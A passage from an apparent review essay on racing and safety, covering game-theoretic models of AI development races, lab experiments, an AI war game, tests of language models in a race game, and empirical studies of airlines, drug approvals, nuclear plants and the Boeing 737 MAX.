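Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium. In the middle row of the table, where the hazard is 0.15 a year, that lag is about 2.4 years. At a hazard of 0.11 a year, pacing is only slightly better than racing, and the longest lag is about five months. Below 0.1 a year, firms do not pace, however open they are. Above 0.25, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag.

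Outside evaluators with access to a company's internal models could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. But the calculation leaves out any danger from models that a company has built but not yet released. If such a model could cause the disaster, secret racing would be less attractive because it would put the company at risk sooner, and the company's rival would have less warning.

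### When information helps

This seems to clash with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that knowing each other's capabilities can make a race more dangerous. In their model, a team learns how strong its rival is and then makes a single choice that the rival cannot respond to. In the pacing model, a firm can respond to what it sees by matching a slowdown, or by punishing a rival's speedup before the rival gains much from it.

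An evaluator who reports a model's capability shows rivals both how close the company is to them and whether it is still holding back. The report is more likely to help if rivals have time to respond. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan argues on similar grounds that reliable monitoring would calm a race while both sides are far from the finish, but that near the end, a side that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

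Emery-Xu and colleagues use four historical cases to illustrate how the effect of information depends on the gap between rivals. They argue that a race is more dangerous when a state wrongly believes it is far behind, or correctly learns that it is close to its rival.

In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the United States, fearing it was far behind, built its own quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and knew that the Soviet Union had only four. By contrast, the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that the rivals were closely matched, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite, which it did four months later. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not provoke a race. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to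 catch up.

The four cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they cannot be used to test it. The missile case also fits the model only in part. If the United States was building missiles because it feared being behind, the build-up should have slowed after 1961. Instead, the country had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's work can contribute to the disaster, for example because both states run dangerous tests. Each state then chooses less safety than it would if only the winner's work mattered, because some of the benefit of its care goes to its rival if the rival wins. Safety falls by at least half if the loser's work matters as much as the winner's, each state considers defeat as bad as disaster, and neither knows its own or its rival's capability. The exception is when the danger is too small for the states to cut safety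 fully in proportion.

### States that can wait before deploying

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a race in which waiting makes a technology safer. Two states learn more about it over time, and the one that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but makes a disaster for both sides more likely.

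In this model, a tie between bitter rivals can be safer than a modest gap. A state that is behind but still has a decent chance of winning may gamble on a version of the technology it barely understands, if it badly wants to stop its rival from winning. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better. A state far behind, with little chance of winning, gives up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a wider gap makes the leader more careful.

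Making a technology safer can increase the total risk, because states become more willing to use it. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, both states deploy their most powerful version whenever they can if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both deploy only the weaker version. A safety improvement that cut the risk per attempt from just over 20% to just under 17% would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

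Safety work can also increase risk in the pacing model. If it lowered the hazard above the threshold from 0.15 to 0.08 a year, firms that had been pacing without risk would start to race. Work that moved the threshold forward faster would have the opposite effect. Large enough safety improvements reduce the risk in Stafford and colleagues' model, and they do not conclude that safety research is harmful. They suggest that researchers may sometimes do better to wait to share their work until they can offer a large improvement. Where a race has several equilibria, they report the least dangerous one, so real races could be more dangerous.

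A state that is behind might also agree to give up one kind of technology if the leader shares other discoveries in return. *The IAEA Solution* models such a pact, in which each side benefits from keeping the agreement, so no outside body has to enforce it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Writers who call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma and those who call it a coordination game disagree about what a side would do if it were sure its rival would hold back. Let *W* be the value of winning with a safe system, *D* the harm a disaster would do to the side deciding, and *q* the chance that the winner's system causes a disaster. If neither side builds, each gets 0.

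Suppose a side that builds while its rival holds back has a probability *q* of causing a disaster with harm *D*, and otherwise gains *W* from winning. Its expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, compared with zero if it holds back too, so holding back is better when *q* exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster is four times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 20%. The race is a coordination game above the cutoff and a prisoner's dilemma below it, provided in the latter case that losing is at least as bad as winning is good. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion with its own model. According to Tan, it found that restraint becomes stable when the harm from losing control of the AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

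Tan's own model seems to contradict this, because the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to race. Suppose *W* is 1, losing costs 1, *D* is 4 and *q* is 40%, and that a side is certain its rival will build. If it builds too, it has an even chance of winning and expects −1.6, compared with −2.2 if it holds back. If *D* were 40, it would expect −16 from building and −16.6 from holding back. Building is better by 0.6 in both cases, because the disaster threatens both sides equally whichever of them wins.

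The two results answer different questions because Tan compares only going first with going second, while Abraham and colleagues also consider an outcome in which nobody deploys. The risk of a large disaster is a good reason to hold back if the rival will too. If the rival will build regardless, that risk is a reason to hold back only if a second competitor would add to the danger, as in Polborn's model, where any careless developer could cause the disaster.

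Above the cutoff, each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. In the example with *D* = 4, a side holds back if it thinks its rival is at least 38% likely to do so. If the harm from losing the race is 5 instead of 1, this threshold rises to 64%. Fear of a rival's victory makes restraint much harder to reach, though the game remains a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

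An agreement also requires each side's own estimate of the chance of disaster to be above the cutoff. A government that puts the chance at 5% may race even if it is sure that its more worried rival will hold back. Better evidence about the danger might change its decision, but persuading it that the rival is trustworthy would not.

Secrecy can create a prisoner's dilemma where the payoffs would otherwise favour coordination. In the middle row of the pacing table, if firms can hide their progress for three years, a firm would be worth 7.1 years of current profit if it raced in secret against a pacing rival, 6.7 if both paced and 5.0 if both raced. Each firm would therefore race, and both would be worse off than if they had paced. If they could hide their progress for only one year, secret racing would be worth 5.7, so a firm that expected its rival to pace would pace too.

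These comparisons also lead Tan to doubt the common hope that a serious but survivable AI accident would serve as a warning and bring rivals together, because the prize for winning would remain. The accident could even speed up the race if each side thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, since a worse disaster gives each more reason to get there first. He thinks the accident would help only if it were severe enough to bring in new rules, such as sharing the prize or making developers put up a deposit that they lose if they deploy without a safety certificate.

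An accident could have a larger effect if restraint by both sides is possible. Suppose it raised both sides' estimate of *q* from 25% to 40% in the example with *D* = 4 and a cost of losing of 1. Each side would then hold back if it thought the other at least 38% likely to do the same, down from 75% before the accident. Rivals who each put that chance at 50% would have raced before the accident but would hold back after it, while rivals who put it at 20% would still race.

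## Experiments and war games

The models above assume that competitors work out their best move. To see what people actually do, researchers can run artificial races, set the level of danger and record every choice. The players have little at stake, so the results are better evidence of how people react to a rival than of how much danger a company would accept.

### A race for two pounds

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to act for a company seeking technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company one step and Unsafe 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, worth £2,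 and players who tied got 50 each. Each round also paid up to 2.4 points, with more for Unsafe than for Safe.

Choosing Unsafe raised a player's risk of a "setback", in which they lost all their points from the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it never hurt their rival.

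The table shows a player's average points if each player makes the same move throughout.

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the risk of a setback is 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe whatever the rival does, and the players do slightly better if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form a coordination game, but restraint was harder to sustain because players could change their move every round. Even in the 90% group, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds against a rival who always chose Safe would win the prize with only a 10% risk of a setback.

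Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly recorded two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's general willingness to take risks to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 participants, from the second round onwards. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, although a winner who chose it that often would face a 34% risk of a setback in the 60% group and a 51% risk in the 90% group. Before the race, the experimenters had measured players' willingness to take risks by having them each pick one of six gambles. These picks did not predict how often players chose Unsafe.

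The experimenters added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly higher than in the other groups in a simple comparison, but not in an analysis that accounted for players' backgrounds and the link between paired players' choices. South Africans made up 67 of the 97 players in the 10% group, compared with 24 of 105 in the 60% group.

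### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the players' choices. They found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and reported that players took more risk when they were behind. Such exploratory results are weaker evidence than a successful preregistered prediction, because a researcher who looks for enough patterns will find some by chance. Testing 20 unrelated factors at the usual 5% significance level gives a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect.

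There is fairly strong evidence that players copy their rivals. For a player who chose Safe in the last round and would otherwise be equally likely to make either move, a rival's Unsafe move raises the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65% in the fullest version of the main analysis. In another analysis, which lets each pair have its own typical level of risk-taking, the chance rises only to 57% and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance. But people also copy each other in many experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so this result is less likely to be a fluke. Copying can also spread restraint, since players were more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so.

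The evidence that players who fall behind are more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect is barely significant in one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It also applies mainly after rounds in which both players chose Safe, when being one step further behind raises a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. But the same analysis implies that among players who chose Unsafe in the last round, those who were further ahead were more likely to choose it again.

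The reversal may arise because Unsafe moves put players ahead, so the players in front include many who would choose Unsafe in any position. That could hide a tendency to take risks when behind. An experimenter could give randomly chosen players a head start to separate the effect of position from players' general tendency to choose Unsafe.

The experiment also cannot show that competition made people less careful, because every participant had a rival. A group with a time limit but no rivals would have provided a comparison.

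### Which strategies spread

The task comes from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which many simulated teams each follow a fixed strategy in races against one another and tend to copy the strategies that earn more. It does not assume that any team calculates its best move. A team's strategy is to always be safe, to always be unsafe, or to start safe and then copy its rival's last move.

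Suppose a race is short, so that winning it matters far more than earnings along the way. Unsafe teams work *s* times as fast as safe ones, but each has a probability *p* of a setback that costs it everything. Let the prize be worth 1 per round at the safe speed. Two safe teams then earn ½ each, and two unsafe teams earn *s*(1 − *p*)/2 each. Teams are therefore better off if all are safe, provided that

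*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

When an unsafe team meets a safe one, it wins and earns *s*(1 − *p*), while the safe team earns nothing. If the two types are equally common, safe teams average ¼ and unsafe teams average ¾ × *s*(1 − *p*). Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, teams become safe without regulation. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe behaviour spreads although all teams would be better off safe, so a rule that made them safe would help them. Below 33%, teams earn more by taking the risk, and such a rule would hold back useful innovation. With five teams in each race, the range in which regulation helps widens to 33–94%, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

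In a long race for a distant prize, teams care more about what they earn each round, and safe behavior can spread even when they would all earn more by being unsafe. In one case Han and colleagues studied, nobody detects unsafe work and safety costs a quarter of each round's total revenue. Teams that start safe and then copy their rival can displace unsafe teams when the risk is above 25%, but teams would earn more if all were unsafe whenever the risk is below 50%. Between 25% and 50%, a regulator that wanted to raise the teams' earnings would encourage them to take more risk.

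Regulators rarely know how large the risk is or how long the race will last. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes later models of a rule that regulators could apply with less of this knowledge. The rule punishes unsafe work only where there is a voluntary commitment to safety. In these models, it greatly reduces harmful unsafe behaviour but, unlike punishing all unsafe work, does not suppress beneficial risk-taking.

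In all these calculations, the benefit to society is the average earnings of the competing teams. Han and colleagues also modeled setbacks that destroyed some or all of a rival's earnings. This made little difference in short races, because a safe team that had lost the race had few earnings to lose. They did not count harm to people outside the race. If a setback also hurt the public, regulation would be worthwhile at lower risks than 33%. The finding that rules can be too strict is therefore most relevant to products whose failures mainly harm their makers.

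Fernández Domingos and Han built a similar model of their own experiment. When its players strongly imitate whoever earns most, the model predicts that 99% of choices will be Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People's choices were far less extreme and did not change between 60% and 90%. The model came closer to these choices when its players imitated success only weakly and often switched strategy at random. The experimenters had also chosen the model's strategies after seeing the results, so the better fit is not independent support for the theory.

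### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven large language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In each round, a model received a description of the game so far and chose Safe or Unsafe without seeing its rival's current choice. Each model played against a copy of itself. The researchers compared 60 records of play per model with those of 340 people.

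Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also differed in how they responded to danger, as the table shows for the five whose results Pham and colleagues broke down by risk level.

| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
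|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 changed its choices most in response to the maximum risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time when that risk was low and almost never when it was high. This pattern is also the most profitable for two players who always make the same move.

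People varied much more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among people, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three. The best predictor of what people did next was their rival's last move, which they tended to copy. GPT-5.4-nano had almost the same average as people but responded little to its rival's last move, so a researcher who used it in place of people would miss the copying.

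When a model's instructions described its company as having a risk-loving executive instead of a very cautious one, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. A company that used such a model to help make decisions could therefore make it much more or less careful just by describing its role differently.

It is unclear how well the seven models understood the game, because Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could work out the current state of the race only 37% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices also changed when the researchers presented the same rules with a different story. The larger models may do better.

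### Intelligence Rising

War games can include diplomacy, secrecy and several kinds of player, all of which these experiments leave out. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI development, typically has four teams, which represent governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a full game takes four to five hours. Its creators tried to make a much shorter version but found that it did not work.

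Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on facilitators' experience of 43 games. Teams often raced, and the international agreements they reached were hard to maintain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because a team that could not protect its technology could lose its lead. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. No team delayed deployment because of safety concerns, even though at least some players were already interested in the risks of AI.

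The game's design may have contributed to this last result. Players know they are in a game about an AI race that will end within hours, so a team that waits may never get to use what it has built. Dice decide some outcomes and facilitators judge others. A facilitator who thinks treaties are fragile may give players more opportunities to break them, and a designer who makes safety research take more resources will see less of it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, some of whom created the game, looked for patterns across games that were not set up as a controlled experiment. Running the same scenario with safety research that takes fewer resources, or with a facilitator who expected cooperation, would show how much of the racing came from the players.

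The games are more useful for finding problems that a formal model might omit. For example, the models in the previous sections don't include theft, but a company that expects a rival to steal its work has less reason to slow down, since the rival could carry on with the stolen technology.

### From players to boards and cabinets

A company's board has much more at stake than a volunteer playing for £2, and it can take months to decide, consult lawyers and negotiate with a competitor it has known for years. The volunteers were anonymous, could not talk to their rivals and had two minutes for each choice. Larger stakes could make board members more careful, but they also make losing more painful, so it is unclear whether a board would take more or fewer risks than the volunteers did. Copying a rival seems more likely to carry over to boards than any particular rate of risk-taking, because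 it appears in many other experiments and does not depend on the size of the prize.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. These players are closer to real cabinet members, but responding to a crisis is a different task from deciding whether to risk causing one. Officials also know that they won't be voted out for a mistake in an exercise.

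The experiment differs most from the theory in who bears the risk. A player who stayed behind was completely safe from setbacks, which made staying behind a sensible plan when the maximum risk was 90%. Coming second would offer no such protection in a catastrophe that harmed everyone. Because players bore the risk themselves, they should also have been more careful than companies that can leave most of the harm to others, yet they chose Unsafe more than half the time.

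Making a setback destroy both players' points would not be enough to test the theory, because the loser of the race has so few points to protect. At a maximum risk of 60%, and assuming setbacks were independent, a player whose rival always chose Unsafe would still average about 11 points by doing the same and 2 by staying safe. In a real catastrophe, people could lose everything they had before the race began. An experiment would come closer to that if players brought earnings from an earlier task into the race and any player's setback could wipe out everybody's earnings.

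## Pressure and safety in airlines, power plants, drug review and science

Researchers have used records from airlines, factories, laboratories and regulators, some going back decades, to test whether safety or quality falls when money is short, a deadline is near or a rival may finish first. The records show how people behave in their real jobs, but nobody assigned the pressure at random, so each result depends on finding a fair comparison.

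### Airline profits and accidents

An airline that is short of money can postpone maintenance, keep old aircraft or train its pilots less. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether accidents became more common after less profitable years. An accident here means an event that kills or seriously injures someone or badly damages an aircraft. In Rose's model, the expected number of accidents in a year is

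flights × exp(β × last year's profit margin + other factors).

The other factors include flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and the general improvement in safety over time. Rose used the previous year's profits because accidents are expensive and could have caused low profits in the same year.

The main estimate of β is −0.97. When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, its accident rate was about 7% lower, for example 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. The estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

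Profitable airlines might be safer only because good managers improve both profits and safety. Rose tested this by comparing each airline with itself in other years. The estimated effect of profits on safety became larger and clearer, so lasting differences in management cannot explain it, though a switch to managers who were worse at both still could.

The link between margins and accidents seems to come mostly from small airlines, where each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2–3% fewer accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect, perhaps because the regulator watched them more closely. Accidents are too rare to confirm that the two groups differ, but reports of less serious hazards from 1981 to 1986 show a clear difference. At small airlines, an extra point of margin was associated with 4–8% fewer reports. Airlines partly decide what to report, but if struggling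 airlines hid more of their problems, the true effect would be larger.

More competition does not necessarily make airlines less safe, even if being short of money does. Rose found no rise in accident risk after the United States stopped controlling airlines' fares and routes in 1978.

An airline with 100,000 flights a year could hardly learn from its own accidents that it had cut too much, because an increase from 3.17 to 3.42 accidents per million flights would mean one extra accident every 40 years.

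A later study by Madsen covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to BYU, the American university that publicised the work, it found that airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below their target. For every 10% by which performance differed from the target, an accident was 7% less likely. On this account, an airline is most dangerous when it can still reach its target by cutting costs a little more, whereas in Rose's model the danger rises steadily as profits fall.

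### Workplaces close to an earnings target

Stock market analysts forecast the profits of listed companies, and managers dislike falling just short. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, used data from the US workplace safety regulator to compare injury rates in firms that met or just beat the forecast with those in firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. The sample was 35,350 yearly records from the workplaces of 868 firms, according to their summary, reprinted in MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017).

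About one worker in 24 was injured in the firms that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 in the others, according to OHS Insider, a workplace safety publication. At those rates, a workplace with 500 employees would have about 21 injuries a year instead of 19, a difference its manager could easily attribute to chance. After Caskey and Ozel accounted for other differences between the firms, the injury rate was 5–15% higher in those that met or just beat the forecast.

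The higher injury rates went with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes safety training and maintenance. General business trouble does not explain the higher rates well, because firms that missed the forecast had fewer injuries. A rush of orders does not explain them well either, because it should have raised injuries at least as much in firms that beat the forecast comfortably. The main remaining explanation is that something else changed in the same year, such as the arrival of an executive who pushed both sales and staff harder.

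Attention from investors can also make workplaces safer. Bradley, Mao and Zhang, in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found lower injury rates in firms that more analysts follow. Those firms were also more likely to tie their chief executive's pay to safety. Analysts may watch a firm's safety throughout the year, even though their forecasts tempt its managers to cut corners when earnings are close to the forecast.

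### Racing to publish a protein structure

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and often compete to publish first. Hill and Stein (*Race to the Bottom*, 2025) studied 20,434 new structures in a public database. The database scores each structure on technical quality, including how fine a detail the experiment could detect, so researchers can measure a structure's quality separately from its importance.

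Hill and Stein used what scientists knew about each protein in advance to predict how many citations its structure would attract. Promising proteins (those at the 90th percentile of predicted citations) were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than unpromising ones (at the 10th). Scientists finished the promising proteins' structures more than two months faster, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to roughly the 24th percentile of quality.

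Differences in difficulty seem to explain little of the quality gap between promising and unpromising proteins. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap by only 10%. Hill and Stein also compared other laboratories with publicly funded structural-genomics groups, which had the task of mapping a wide variety of proteins and had weaker reasons to be first. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. Their quality gap was much smaller, though it should have been just as large if difficulty caused the whole gap. The difference suggests that competition lowers the quality of promising structures by about 0.4 standard deviations. On unpromising proteins, where there was little competition, the two kinds of laboratory produced work of similar quality.

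Some doubt remains because the publicly funded groups mostly worked on simpler, less popular proteins. But Hill and Stein also ran a survey that randomly varied how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought they had more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

Protein scientists hurried even though the reward for coming first was not enormous. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams who lost such a race received 21% fewer citations than the winners. Many models of AI races assume a much larger reward, with the winner taking everything, or at least half of the industry's value.

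Later teams usually produced a better structure, which restored most of the lost quality but cost about $120,000 each time. The hasty team kept the credit, while someone else paid for the repeat work, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost a total of between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

### Deadlines at the drug regulator

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs. That year, Congress let it charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. The FDA now promises to decide on 90% of applications within a set time, usually ten months, or six for drugs that fill an urgent need. If it is late too often, it risks losing funding for its staff.

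Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008 that 14% of drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. A serious problem meant withdrawal from the market or a new "black box" warning, the strongest a drug label can carry. The FDA could not reproduce the figures. One of its deputy directors also said that the vast majority of drugs are approved at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

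Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings and said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others. Those 88 drugs are 28% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the deputy director's "vast majority" unless the two sides defined the deadline differently.

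The classification matters because the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If four of the 13 belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, a gap that chance could easily produce.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) repeated the analysis with 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007. Drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The deadlines affected when the FDA made decisions. For urgent drugs still under review, approval was eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as likely as in the eighth. There was no such peak before the deadlines existed.

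Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and leave the doubtful ones until just before the deadline. If so, the difference would be better explained by which drugs were left than by the rush. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for how urgent each drug was, how many treatments for the same disease already existed and how many drugs the company had brought to market. Their comparison group also included drugs approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably doubtful too.

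*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) examines informal deadlines, which are less related to how difficult a drug is to review. Approvals surge at the end of each month, before holidays and especially in December, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020). Drugs approved in these surges were linked to more hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. Reviewers still choose which files to clear before a holiday, but the result makes haste a more likely explanation for the safety problems.

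Carpenter and colleagues explain why the FDA, a public agency with no profits to protect, might hurry. Everyone can see when it misses a deadline, and it could lose funding soon afterwards. A bad approval may take years to come to light, and the damage to the agency's reputation is hard to measure. The FDA therefore has a short horizon, like a firm facing an earnings report.

The deadlines may still do more good than harm. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, and patients benefit from getting an effective drug more than a year earlier. The studies compare drugs approved at different times under deadlines, so they cannot show whether patients were better off without deadlines.

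Longer review also seems to have helped at nuclear plants. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that a 10% longer review of a reactor's operating licence was followed by about 4% fewer reportable safety events. Regulators probably spend longest on the plants that worry them most, but that would tend to link longer reviews with more events, so it cannot explain the result.

### Nuclear plants under profit-seeking owners

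In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of US nuclear plants passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity on the open market. Critics expected the new owners to cut spending on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these plants with the change over the same years at plants that kept regulated prices.

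The plants with new owners had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The plants also produced much more electricity, which on its own would have given more chances for something to go wrong.

Lei and Tsai's *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety* (2019) weakens the claim that safety improved. After correcting the data on emergency shutdowns, they found a much smaller effect, which is not statistically significant without the data from 2008 and 2009. They still found no sign that the sales made plants less safe.

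Hausman suggests that the profit motive made the new owners careful because an unsafe plant shuts down and earns nothing. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If each sells for $30 more than it costs to produce, a shutdown loses $720,000 a day. Under the old rules, regulators set prices to cover a utility's costs, so its owners bore less of the loss. Many of the buyers already ran several reactors, and their experience may explain as much as the profit motive does.

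This incentive covers only failures that interrupt production. Hausman could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, so she had to assume that it falls when smaller failures do. She also expects the incentive to weaken at a plant that is about to close, and stresses that it depends on a regulator who can shut down a dangerous plant.

A plant owner who wants to avoid shutdowns may resist a safety inspection that requires one. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected to the cost, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure.

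Owners also have little reason to limit the damage from an accident that has already destroyed their plant. *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, reports that after the Fukushima accident US owners spent many millions of dollars on pumps and generators to prevent a meltdown, which would destroy their reactor, but nothing on filters to reduce the radiation released by one. The filters would protect the neighbours, to whom the owner's liability is capped by law. However, the NRC had required extra cooling equipment but not filters, so the owners' preferences only partly explain their spending.

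### How soon failure reaches the person who decides

Across these settings, safety held up best where failure hurt the controller quickly, visibly and often enough to learn from.

| Decision | Gain from pressing on | When failure costs the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect a reactor's maintenance | A smaller repair bill | Within days, if the plant shuts down |
| Overwork staff to meet a forecast | A better reception from investors | Soon, but workers bear much of the harm |
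| Publish a hasty protein structure | Credit for being first | Rarely, because a later team pays for the repair |
| Approve a doubtful drug on time | Secure funding | Years later, if at all |
| Cut maintenance at a struggling airline | Cash now | Probably not for years |

The five settings differ in many other ways, so the table suggests an explanation without proving it. Caskey and Ozel provide a closer test, because all the firms they studied faced the same kind of pressure. The link between forecasts and injuries was stronger where a firm's insurance premiums depended less on its injury claims, which suggests that firms protected workers better when injuries cost them more.

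The airline result also shows that the threat of a large loss may not be enough to make a firm careful. A crash can ruin an airline, but an airline close to bankruptcy has little left to lose, like Shavell's electric utility. It may also go for years without a crash after cutting maintenance and conclude that the cuts were harmless.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its short-haul jet. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets, and Boeing chose to put new engines on its 737, which was quicker. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manuals. Boeing had also promised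 Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a strong reason to present the changes as minor.

Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the aircraft, for 20 months in the United States, and the grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. In 2020 the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to endanger passengers by cutting costs and protecting its schedule.

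Boeing and Airbus had been rivals for decades while flying became much safer, so competition cannot be the whole explanation. The committee also blamed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, which had left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

The loss was visible and enormous, but it came too late to influence the design. By the time of the first crash, airlines had been flying the 737 MAX for 17 months and Boeing had taken thousands of orders. An earlier warning, from a simulator test in 2012, had no financial consequences for Boeing. In that test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would respond within about four seconds.

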